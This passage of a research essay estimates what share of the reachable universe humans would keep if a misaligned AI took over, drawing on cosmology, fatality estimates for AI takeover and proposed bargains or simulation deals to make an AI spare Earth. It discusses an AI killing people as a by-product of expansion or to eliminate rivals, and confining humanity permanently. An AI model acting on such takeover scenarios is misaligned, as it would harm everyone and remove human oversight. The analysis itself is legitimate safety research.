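Some starlight will go to waste while the probes travel, since even at light speed an expanding civilization would take 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99% of them. This loss is minor because a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass over its whole life. Matter spiraling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, about 80 times as much. If only the AI can exploit this, Earth's share, measured by light, falls by about two more orders of magnitude.

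If humans can also extract energy from mass, the comparison changes in their favor. Feeding one ten-thousandth of Earth's mass to a black hole would yield about 500 times as much energy as all the sunlight that will fall on Earth in the next billion years. With that technology, mass would matter more than sunlight to humans left with only Earth, so the shares by mass would be the relevant ones.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

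A further argument, about time, could in principle outweigh everything else. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a computer must use energy whenever it erases information. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's heat. Some computers could avoid most erasure by running every step reversibly, but even they make occasional errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit.

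The coldest natural surroundings are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by radiation from the event horizon. A given amount of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources early, store them and sleep until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offer it as a reason nobody has seen aliens. On their figures, Earth's mass-energy, used in the cold era, would power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe used now.

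The full factor of 10³⁰ would be hard to achieve, even by their own account. A civilization the size of a supercluster, running close to the temperature floor, would have to pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to let the heat escape. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects cause most of the errors, so further cooling stops helping. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when the same amount of energy will allow a few hundred million times as much computation as it does now. Ord treats the factor of 10³⁰ as an upper bound because nobody knows whether any hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures.

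Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think that the argument for waiting fails at an earlier step, the assumption that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things at different temperatures. A heat engine running between a hot body and a cold one can provide the power to erase errors from the computer's memory and can move the disorder this removes into the cold body, without using the background radiation. Erasing errors uses up order, or "negentropy", and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature and at any date. Waiting gains nothing until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up that matter's negentropy, so that everything is at the same temperature.

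This seems right, and it removes the reason to sit idle now, but the cold era may still have value. In the simple model that Bennett and colleagues analyze, a civilization whose matter has all settled to one temperature can still gain by waiting, and the number of erasures it can then perform is inversely proportional to the final temperature of the sky. An AI could therefore compute for billions of years and still get this gain afterwards. Bennett and colleagues doubt that the gain would hold in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

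The effect of this bonus on *s* depends on whether humans can benefit from it too. If people on Earth can store matter and last as long as the AI does, the bonus multiplies the value of both civilizations equally and *s* stays the same. If human civilization ends when Earth becomes uninhabitable, only the AI benefits, and *s* could fall by up to 30 further orders of magnitude. Because the size of the bonus is so doubtful, and *s* is already negligible on a linear view without it, it is better to leave the lower end of the range at 10⁻³².

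### Far-flung settlements and rival civilizations

The corrections in the other direction matter more, because they could make the endowment smaller and Earth's share larger. Olson calculates that if a civilization expands at close to light speed, no signal could ever reach home from seven eighths of the volume it finally occupies. At 26% of light speed, the fraction is still half. Someone who thinks distant settlements have value only if they can send a signal home should therefore count about an eighth of the endowment in the near-light-speed case, which multiplies *s* by eight.

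A stricter condition, that all parts of a civilization stay in touch forever, shrinks the endowment to a single group of galaxies held together by gravity. If that is the Local Group, the Milky Way is one galaxy in 55 instead of one in 20 billion, and Earth's share rises by more than eight orders of magnitude. Few people who hold a linear view would accept this condition, since happiness in a distant galaxy presumably still counts even if no one elsewhere can learn of it.

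Other civilizations are a more serious possibility. In a 2021 paper in *The Astrophysical Journal*, Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson try to explain why humans seem to have appeared oddly early. If intelligence requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should evolve around long-lived stars in the far future, not 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They propose that expanding civilizations, which Hanson calls "grabby aliens", will before long fill most of space and prevent newcomers from evolving there, so any species that evolves independently has to do so early.

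They fitted this model to the number of difficult steps in the history of life on Earth, the date of humanity's arrival and the absence of visible alien territory. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, although the light that would reveal them has not reached us. Each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

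If humanity could fairly have expected at most 30 million galaxies rather than 20 billion, the endowment is smaller by a factor of between about 700 and 200,000. One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* suggested dividing by 1,000 "or something", which falls within that range. Earth's share by sunlight would then be between 3 × 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻²⁴, depending on that factor and on which estimate of total starlight is used. If humans kept a whole galaxy instead of Earth, their share would be between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵.

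No other civilization seems to have reached us, which is evidence against such crowding. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilization setting out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of 2.6 million galaxies. With a start five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million. If expansion is as easy as they argue, civilizations that attempt it must be rare.

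But this evidence is weaker than it looks. If aliens had arrived a billion years ago and used the solar system for themselves, humans would not exist to notice, so every species that evolves independently will find that nobody has come yet. An empty sky also gives little reassurance about fast expanders, because Ord shows that a civilization spreading at nearly light speed would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it coming. Olson considers collisions between expanding civilizations "possible and even quite likely", depending on how far one trusts this sort of reasoning from our own existence. Such reasoning is contested, and accepting or rejecting it changes the estimate by three to five orders of magnitude.

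Alien neighbors would also complicate the zero point of the scale. If humans died out and left no successor, aliens would eventually settle part of the space humanity left unused. An AI that confined humans to Earth and filled the rest with worthless machinery would keep those aliens out. If the aliens would have used that space well, confinement could score below extinction on a linear view, even if the AI caused no suffering.

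### If dark energy is changing

All these distances also depend on dark energy, the unidentified cause of the expansion's acceleration. Cosmologists describe it by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, *w*. In the standard model, *w* is always exactly −1. When Ord wrote, measurements had shown it to be within about 10% of that value.

A 10% error in *w* would hardly matter. Putting a constant *w* of −0.9 into the travel integral gives a limit of about 19 billion light years and 60% more volume, while −1.1 gives about 14 billion light years and a third less volume. If *w* were below −1, the expansion of space would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and perhaps atoms in a "Big Rip". Davis thinks this unlikely because such models are theoretically unstable.

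Above −1/3, the expansion would no longer accelerate and the limit would disappear. That possibility became less remote in March 2025, when scientists from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) combined their map of millions of galaxies with observations of supernovae and of the radiation from the Big Bang. They found that dark energy that changes over time fits the data better than a constant. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalog, which is suggestive but below the five that physicists normally require to claim a discovery.

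The DESI team used a standard formula that Davis also gives, *w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), in which *w*₀ is the present value and *w*ₐ measures the change. One of the fits has *w*₀ at about −0.75 and *w*ₐ at about −0.86. If the formula continues to hold with these values, *w* will pass −1/3 once distances have grown by about another 50%, and dark energy will then dwindle to nothing. But the formula is a convenient summary of the past, and no theory supports extending it into the future. A different curve could fit the same data and preserve the limit on what we can reach.

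The limit would disappear if, to take an extreme case, dark energy vanished today and only matter governed the expansion. Light leaving now would reach places now about 380 billion light years away within ten trillion years, while the smallest stars were still burning. The reachable volume would be about 12,000 times as large as under the standard model, so Earth's share would be about four orders of magnitude smaller, and smaller still for a civilization prepared to travel longer.

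Ord doubts that such a universe would provide unlimited resources. Most matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and in a large enough universe every expanding civilization will eventually meet others on all sides, however rare they are. If Hanson and his coauthors are right, this will happen within about two billion years. Even under the standard model, only about a third of today's reachable galaxies will be out of range by then. In that case, the size of the endowment would depend on neighboring civilizations, and the fate of dark energy would make almost no difference to *s*.

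## How large a reservation the AI might leave, and whether it could grow

Confinement to Earth is the standard case, but an AI that spares people could leave them much less than a planet, or much more. How much it leaves them depends on how much it must give up to spare them and on why it spares them.

### The price of keeping people alive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He expects that about half of the people then alive would die, and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

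About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion. An AI with no reason to hold back might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and material, killing people as a by-product. The takeover itself accounts for roughly five points. Another four come from the possibility that the AI actively wants people dead, or altered so drastically that they might as well be.

Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AI will have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and 20% likely that a slight motive won't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and suffices. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, with more than a thousandth of the weight in the AI's decisions, which slightly raises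 the odds of survival.

Even a slight motive can be enough for the AI to spare people, because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and keeping humans only as uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) perhaps a trillionth. Both fractions are far larger than Earth's share of the reachable universe's starlight, which is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, because nearly all of the resources would be lost through delay. To keep people alive, the AI has to build its first factories more slowly, or somewhere else, and each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach.

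Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the AI down by less than a month. A full month's delay would lose the AI 1/12 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, of the endowment. If the endowment's stars shine as brightly as 10²⁰ Suns, the AI would give up the light of 1.7 billion Suns so that humans could have less than a billionth of the Sun's light. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as much light as humans would receive. At this rate, a delay of about two days would lose the AI a trillionth of the endowment.

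An AI that had already accepted a month's delay could therefore leave humans far more and lose almost nothing extra. Leaving them the Sun's whole output as well would increase its loss by less than a billionth. If humans end up with only Earth, or with less, it is unlikely to be because the AI wanted to save resources.

### Why a low price may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose about the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who might like it.

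Some readers objected that Arnault gives to charity. Yudkowsky explained in a follow-up that he meant the comparison to show only that Arnault's wealth alone is no reason to expect him to buy a $77 cookie, though he easily could if he wanted one. Likewise, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare Earth. An AI that did want people alive would hardly need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

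This is correct, and Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that such an AI would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because they might build another superintelligence that could become its rival. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilization could make that danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, points out that several superintelligent police officers for every human would need few resources compared with the energy that keeps the humans alive. So the danger people pose could give the AI a strong reason to kill them during the takeover, but only a weak one once it is secure.

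### Concern that survives training

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that learning from human writing, or partly successful work on alignment, could give an AI a slight regard for humanity, like the regard people might have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. A mature AI could keep its own values from drifting, so even faint regard might last indefinitely.

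Nesov's main argument for permanent disempowerment as the likely default is that a superintelligence could provide technology with almost no resources and would need to ration only matter. An AI that cared even slightly about humans would, on this argument, give them a good life in a small territory. Nesov puts the chance of extinction at 20%, close to Greenblatt's figure.

One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects that this balance is very fragile. If the AI valued humans slightly less, it would let them die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it would share power. But on Greenblatt's figures, an AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to humans might save them as uploads, while one willing to devote a thousandth would still keep practically everything. Those fractions are nine orders of magnitude apart, and an AI could easily fall between them.

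A more serious difficulty is that caring a little can mean two different things. A reply to Greenblatt describes an AI that assigns −1 to killing a living person, +10 to whatever humans would do with a star, and +1,000 to what it could do with the star itself. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. With about 2 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, it would lose that many in less than two hours of delay, so it would not wait a month to spare everyone. Even if it found a quick way to spare them, it would never give them a star, because it always gets more from using the star itself.

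An AI's slight concern for people reliably protects them only if the AI reserves a share of its resources for them however rich it becomes, or rules out killing them. A commenter on Soares's essay thinks an AI could come to rule out killing people by default, because it would respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, even if it wouldn't want to create humans if there were none. This respect might save Earth from almost any industrial plan, but it wouldn't give people anything they don't already have.

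Soares doubts that even this much is likely. He thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as achieving full alignment. An AI that cared about "something like humans" would probably build an improved imitation and discard the originals. He still doesn't rule out "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo". The person who proposed the star example gives at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AI cares for any reason, including trade, while Greenblatt gives 85%. Such a wide gap isn't surprising, because nobody has observed a superintelligence's settled preferences.

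### What humans could sell, and who else might pay

An AI with no regard for people might still trade with them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that humans own. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it if humans can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it.

Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival one, the AI limits what it takes so that they stay. If they can't leave, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, as a secure autocrat taxes his subjects without ruining them. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay in advance. On this model, the worst outcome requires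 an AI that ignores the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

In the model, human output is always worth having. Yudkowsky disputes this with an example of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. His efficient country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and his inefficient one needs 50. If each shifts toward what it does relatively well and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours. The calculation leaves out that the efficient country could take the other's land instead. Horses kept their relative strengths after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. For trade to be the AI's better option, humans would have to produce more of what it wants from Earth's sunlight than it could produce itself, which would be an odd coincidence.

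Thompson's mechanisms are therefore most plausible early on, while the AI still depends on human labor, factories or permission. Nesov thinks this period could be long. The first AIs able to advance technology without human help would face their own alignment problem, since a superintelligence might not share their goals either, so they might enforce a decades-long pause on building one. During that time, humans could ask for much more than Earth, but they would also need some assurance that the AI would honor the deal once they could no longer punish it.

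The reward for sparing humans could also come from another civilization. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that some civilization like ours succeeds at alignment and settles a large part of its universe. It could then run many simulations of worlds in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. It would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that rewrote its own code so as never to harm humans and to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. A young AI couldn't tell whether its own world was one of these simulations.

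Suppose the AI thinks with probability *p* that it is in a simulation where it would get ten planets for sparing Earth. By sparing Earth, it gains 10*p* planets on average and loses 1 − *p*, so it should spare Earth if *p* is above 1/11. But sparing Earth would also delay the AI, and a year's delay would lose it galaxies rather than planets. Matolcsi replies that enough people would commit one ten-millionth of their future resources to make up for even that loss.

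Soares objects, by Matolcsi's account, that the civilizations that succeed could be far too rare to offer the AI enough. If ours is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, they would struggle to secure even one star for those that fail. They might also prefer to use their resources for other things. Matolcsi answers that the relevant civilizations need only be roughly similar to ours, and some of those may have had much better odds. The prospect of such a bargain could give the AI a reason to spare Earth, but that depends on how an unfamiliar mind reasons about simulations, and some very shrewd people never take such arguments seriously. Matolcsi also concedes that the bargain loses value if value is proportional to resources, because the successful civilization gives up ten planets so that another can keep one.

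### From stored minds to a thousandth of everything

The table gives the value of five reservations if the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the cosmos. The linear figures assume that humans use their resources perfectly. The bounded figures use the hyperbolic tangent. They assume a total wellbeing of 1.1 units for the people of Earth, a tenth of that for the uploads, and more for larger reservations in proportion to their light.

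| Reservation | What might produce it | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads on 800 gigawatts | Faint concern, or the hope of selling human minds to aliens | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.11 |
| Earth | Respect for people who already exist, or a reward from simulators | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.80 |
| Solar system | The same motives in a patient AI | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 |
| An average galaxy | A wish to let humanity grow, or an early deal | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 |
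| A thousandth of everything | Strong concern, or a deal with humans who still hold real power | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Keeping people as uploads takes the fewest resources, and an AI might store them for purely commercial reasons, in case it meets aliens who would pay for them. Uploads that are stored but never run contain no lives and are worth nothing on either view. Greenblatt also mentions shelters, where people could keep their bodies while the AI wrecks the planet outside. Buyers might pay more for some arrangements than others. Matolcsi would reward an AI with ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth but only two for running them as uploads.

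If humans get the solar system from the start, the AI would give up more than the system's size suggests. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the next star is 4.25 light years away. If an AI had to reach that star before it could expand in earnest, it would lose more than four years and, as a result, at least 17 galaxies. But if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that launching the probes takes only hours of the Sun's output, the AI could use the Sun first and hand it over afterwards, losing almost nothing.

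A galaxy is the first reservation that requires a different kind of motive. An AI would leave humans one only if it wanted humanity to flourish on a larger scale or had promised it. By giving up a galaxy, the AI would lose about as much as it would from a three-month delay, so some AIs that would accept the loss from keeping Earth habitable could accept this one as well. Nesov suggests that humans might receive a share this large as a portion of the computing done throughout the AI's territory, rather than as a separate region.

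Greenblatt's 30% chance of a motive above one thousandth concerns the AI's motivation to keep people alive, which takes less than a billionth of its resources, so it doesn't imply that humans have a fair chance of getting a thousandth of the cosmos. But even if only one in a hundred of these strongly motivated AIs handed over a thousandth of everything, the expected value on a linear view would be 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 10²³ times what Earth is worth. Someone with a linear view who has a chance to bargain should therefore pursue the largest reservations, even when they are unlikely to get them. On the bounded view in the table, moving from uploads to Earth gains 0.69, adding the solar system gains another 0.2, and nothing beyond that is worth any risk.

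### The chance of release

Confinement as defined here is permanent, but people living under it couldn't be sure of that. Suppose they have a probability *r* of one day regaining the cosmos, a fraction *k* of it is still within reach by then, and they use it about as well as humans would have if they had never lost it (the human baseline, *h*). On a linear view, the chance of release is worth *r* × *k* × *h*.

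If *r* is one in a billion, *k* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.1, their product is 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 16 billion billion times Earth's value. The product would equal Earth's value only if *r* fell to about 6 × 10⁻²⁹, roughly the chance of getting 94 heads in a row from a fair coin. Few people could justify that much confidence about how an AI will behave over a billion years. On a linear view, anyone uncertain whether the confinement will last should not put its expected value anywhere near 10⁻³². On the bounded view, the same one-in-a-billion chance adds at most 0.2 billionths to the 0.8 that people already have.

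Matolcsi describes one way humans could end up with more than Earth. Some AIs might want only to survive, protect their own reward signal, or finish a hard but limited task. Such an AI could build a successor aligned with humanity, keep a protected corner for itself and hand over everything else. In Matolcsi's scheme, simulators would guarantee the AI's survival if it did this, but would give it only a 50% chance of survival if it left people alone on Earth. An AI that began by confining people might also change its mind after longer reflection.

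Yudkowsky gives two good reasons to expect few AIs with limited ambitions. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find it easiest to build a tireless one to work for it. But these reasons don't make the chance of an AI with limited ambitions anywhere near as small as the chance of 94 coin tosses all landing heads.

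Humans could hardly force their own release. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, thinks that whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun is likely to gain a decisive advantage, unless AI has already decided the outcome. The argument is that when larger economies grow faster, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade will own an ever larger share. The discussion also includes doubts that dominance would be permanent, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation damages equipment. Those doubts have some force when rivals of similar strength compete for the solar system. But if humans are confined to Earth, the AI starts with everything else, so human resources can't grow unless it permits them to.

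Distant galaxies are receding out of reach, but slowly compared with the time people have left on Earth. Unless the AI moves people or shields the planet, that time is about a billion years, and 80% of today's reachable volume will still be in range at the end of it. The same limit applies to an order from the AI telling its distant colonies to withdraw, since the order would travel no faster than light. If sent within a billion years, it could still reach at least 80% of the volume, though it would free that volume only if the colonies obeyed and hadn't used up what they held. Expansion would put most of the volume out of reach only if the AI kept people alive elsewhere and released them many billions of years later.

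## How many minds Earth alone could support

Earth would be the same resource share, *s*, whether it held farms and cities or was covered in computers full of happy minds. Human efficiency, *u*, the value people get from each unit of their resources, would differ between the two, perhaps by a factor of many millions. That difference matters enormously on some moral views and hardly at all on others.

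### Lives in biological bodies

The number of people who could ever live on Earth is the population, times the years the planet stays habitable, divided by the length of a life. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gets 10¹⁶ lives by assuming a population of only a billion for a billion years, with each person living a century. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) uses a population of 11 billion, roughly what the United Nations projects for 2100, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ lives over the same period. Published estimates of how many people Earth can sustain range from two billion to trillions, so even 10¹⁹ lives is imaginable.

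Newberry's own total for a humanity that never leaves Earth is much lower, at least 10¹⁴, because it assumes humanity lasts only a million years, a rough guess at how long the species would survive natural hazards. An AI that confined humans to Earth could remove most of those hazards, so how long the planet stays habitable is the more relevant limit.

How long Earth stays habitable depends on a slow reaction between rain and rock that removes carbon dioxide from the air. As the Sun brightens and the rain warms, the reaction speeds up, which cools the planet but deprives plants of the carbon dioxide they need. Most researchers used to expect plants to starve in about a billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cite recent evidence that the reaction speeds up only weakly with warmth. Carbon dioxide would then fall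 less, and land plants could survive until heat killed them 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. The later date assumes that plants can tolerate 65 °C, as one grass can for hours a day with the help of a fungus that carries a particular virus.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate that plants could survive for another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on how rock weathering responds to warming and how little carbon dioxide they can live on. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that plants will probably last at least another billion years, but that large random swings in volcanic gas could kill them sooner.

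Using these dates would at most double the number of lives, and people would need cooled buildings long before the last plants died. A sunshade in space could keep Earth cool for longer if the AI allowed one, but the Sun will leave its stable phase in about five billion years, so even a sunshade would multiply the number of lives by only five. For people in biological bodies, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ lives is a fairly solid estimate.

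### How much power a digital mind needs

The number of digital minds Earth could support is much less certain. It depends on how much of Earth's 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight goes to computers, how many operations they perform per joule, and how many operations per second a mind requires.

Today's computers vary widely in efficiency. The second most efficient supercomputer in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) performs 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule on high-precision numbers. AI chips perform far more operations per joule because they use much less precise numbers. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center built from its Vera Rubin chips can perform 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10¹³ per joule.

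*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a best estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule as the limit for conventional chips, more than 200 times the Rubin figure. Such chips lose energy as heat whenever they switch a transistor or charge a wire, and a four-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. Leading chips have become 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate they would reach the limit in about 16 years.

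Landauer's principle, introduced earlier, sets a more basic limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. Resetting a bit to 0 merges two possible states into one, and the surroundings must become more disordered to compensate, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If an operation erases 30 bits, one for each transistor that Ho and colleagues think it must switch, a joule allows at most 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

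Reversible computers could exceed even this limit, because they avoid most erasure. Sandberg and colleagues explain that such a computer can keep all its intermediate results, output the answer and then retrace its steps to the starting state.

The number of operations per second a mind needs is also in dispute. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. One argument for an upper limit uses Landauer's principle, which implies that a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

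The AI researcher Tim Dettmers gives a higher figure for the requirement, 10²¹, and calls even that an underestimate. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to Dettmers, treats the question as open because little is known about how efficiently brain-like algorithms could run after serious investment.

The table combines these figures into three cases, in which each mind lives at ordinary human speed for a century.

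| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight used | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Operations per joule | 7 × 10¹⁰ (a 2026 supercomputer) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ (ceiling for conventional chips) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ (Landauer limit) |
| Operations per second per mind | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ |
| Watts per mind | 1.4 million | 0.2 | 0.0000009 |
| Minds at one time | 1.2 billion | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Lives in a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

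In the low case, computers hold fewer minds than there are people today, so digital minds are no improvement. But that case is very pessimistic about technology. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the Rubin data center could already run one on 50 watts, half of what a human body uses. Newberry estimates that 1% of Earth's sunlight could run 140 trillion minds at 12 watts each. At the brain's 20 watts, it could run 85 trillion. Even if a mind needs 10²¹ operations per second, as Dettmers estimates, the middle case allows 80 billion minds at a time.

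These numbers leave out losses in turning light into electricity, and Carlsmith warns that memory and communication often limit computers more than raw operations do. Neither is likely to matter much compared with the 14 orders of magnitude between the low and high cases.

### Waste heat and the energy in Earth's mass

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, but running them on sunlight adds little to the heat Earth already has to shed, because most of that light would have warmed the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from light that Earth now reflects into space, about 30% of the total. If perfectly dark panels caught a tenth of all sunlight, the planet would warm by roughly 3 °C, before counting any feedback from clouds and water vapor. In the high case, the panels would catch all sunlight, which would warm the planet by about 27 °C and leave no biosphere, because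 nothing could grow in the dark beneath them.

Over a billion years, Earth will receive about 5 × 10³³ joules of sunlight. Earth's mass is equivalent to 5 × 10⁴¹ joules (by *E* = *mc*²), a hundred million times as much, but most of that energy is very hard to extract. Fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would yield only as much energy as three million years of sunlight. Fusing the oceans' ordinary hydrogen would yield about 20 times as much as a billion years of sunlight, but no known reactor design can do this, and it would consume the oceans. Most of the planet is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. Iron can't release energy through fusion or fission, and the others fuse only at a billion degrees or more.

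If humans could feed the whole planet to a black hole at the 5.7% yield mentioned earlier, they would get 3 × 10⁴⁰ joules, but they could use it only as fast as they could get rid of the heat. A surface the size of Earth's at 100 °C, about as hot as ordinary chips can run, radiates 5.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is only three times the sunlight Earth receives. Using up the energy at that rate would take nearly two million billion years.

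Energy from mass could therefore at most triple the number of digital minds within a billion years. To support more, humans would need either far more time or room in space for enormous radiators, and the AI would have to allow either one. Earth's share of the cosmos is larger when measured by mass instead of sunlight, but humans couldn't make full use of that mass without the same extra time or room.

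### Minds that gain more from the same resources

So far, each digital life has counted the same as a human one. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that designed minds could also be much better off than humans. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they describe nine ways to create one.

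Digital minds need fewer resources to live well, because they don't need houses, transport or medicine, and virtual goods can meet many of their other wants. They can also run thousands of times faster than brains. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware, so where energy is scarce, speed gives each individual more years of experience without adding many to the planet's total. Similarly, copying minds quickly only fills the available computers sooner.

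Engineered minds could also have better experiences than humans do. Evolution shaped pleasure and pain to spread genes, and boredom, tolerance and hunger limit human enjoyment. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution also made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating can improve them nearly as much. An engineer could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human torments, and could leave out most of the suffering.

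The argument can also be made on theories that don't equate wellbeing with pleasure. If wellbeing means getting what you want, a designer could create minds whose desires are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers wouldn't count such a desire, but ordinary desires for friendship or knowledge could also be easier to satisfy in a virtual world. If wellbeing consists in goods such as achievement and moral virtue, digital minds might have more of these too.

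The size of the minds could also matter. The best use of a planet is a vast number of tiny minds if wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were ideal. If giant minds are best, the ideal ones might need more than a planet, and people confined to Earth could then never reach a *u* of 1, however wisely they used it.

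*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument mixes up the claim that a single digital mind could gain more from resources than any human with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by being numerous. The distinction matters for what we owe to each individual, but not for *u*, because *u* measures total value per unit of resources.

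### Whether computers can host anyone at all

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. Their claims about pleasure depend on this assumption, but some of their claims about preferences don't, since a system can pursue goals without feeling anything. Carlsmith's estimates don't show whether the assumption is true, because they cover only the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, and a machine could conceivably perform all of those without any experience.

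The usual argument that computers could be conscious is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that behave identically. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say at which chip their experience would fade. Critics answer that behavior might be a poor guide to consciousness in such a case. The philosopher John Searle held that simulating a brain doesn't create a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. More recently, the neuroscientist Anil Seth has defended a related view, that consciousness may depend on being alive, which involves regulating a metabolism and maintaining a body.

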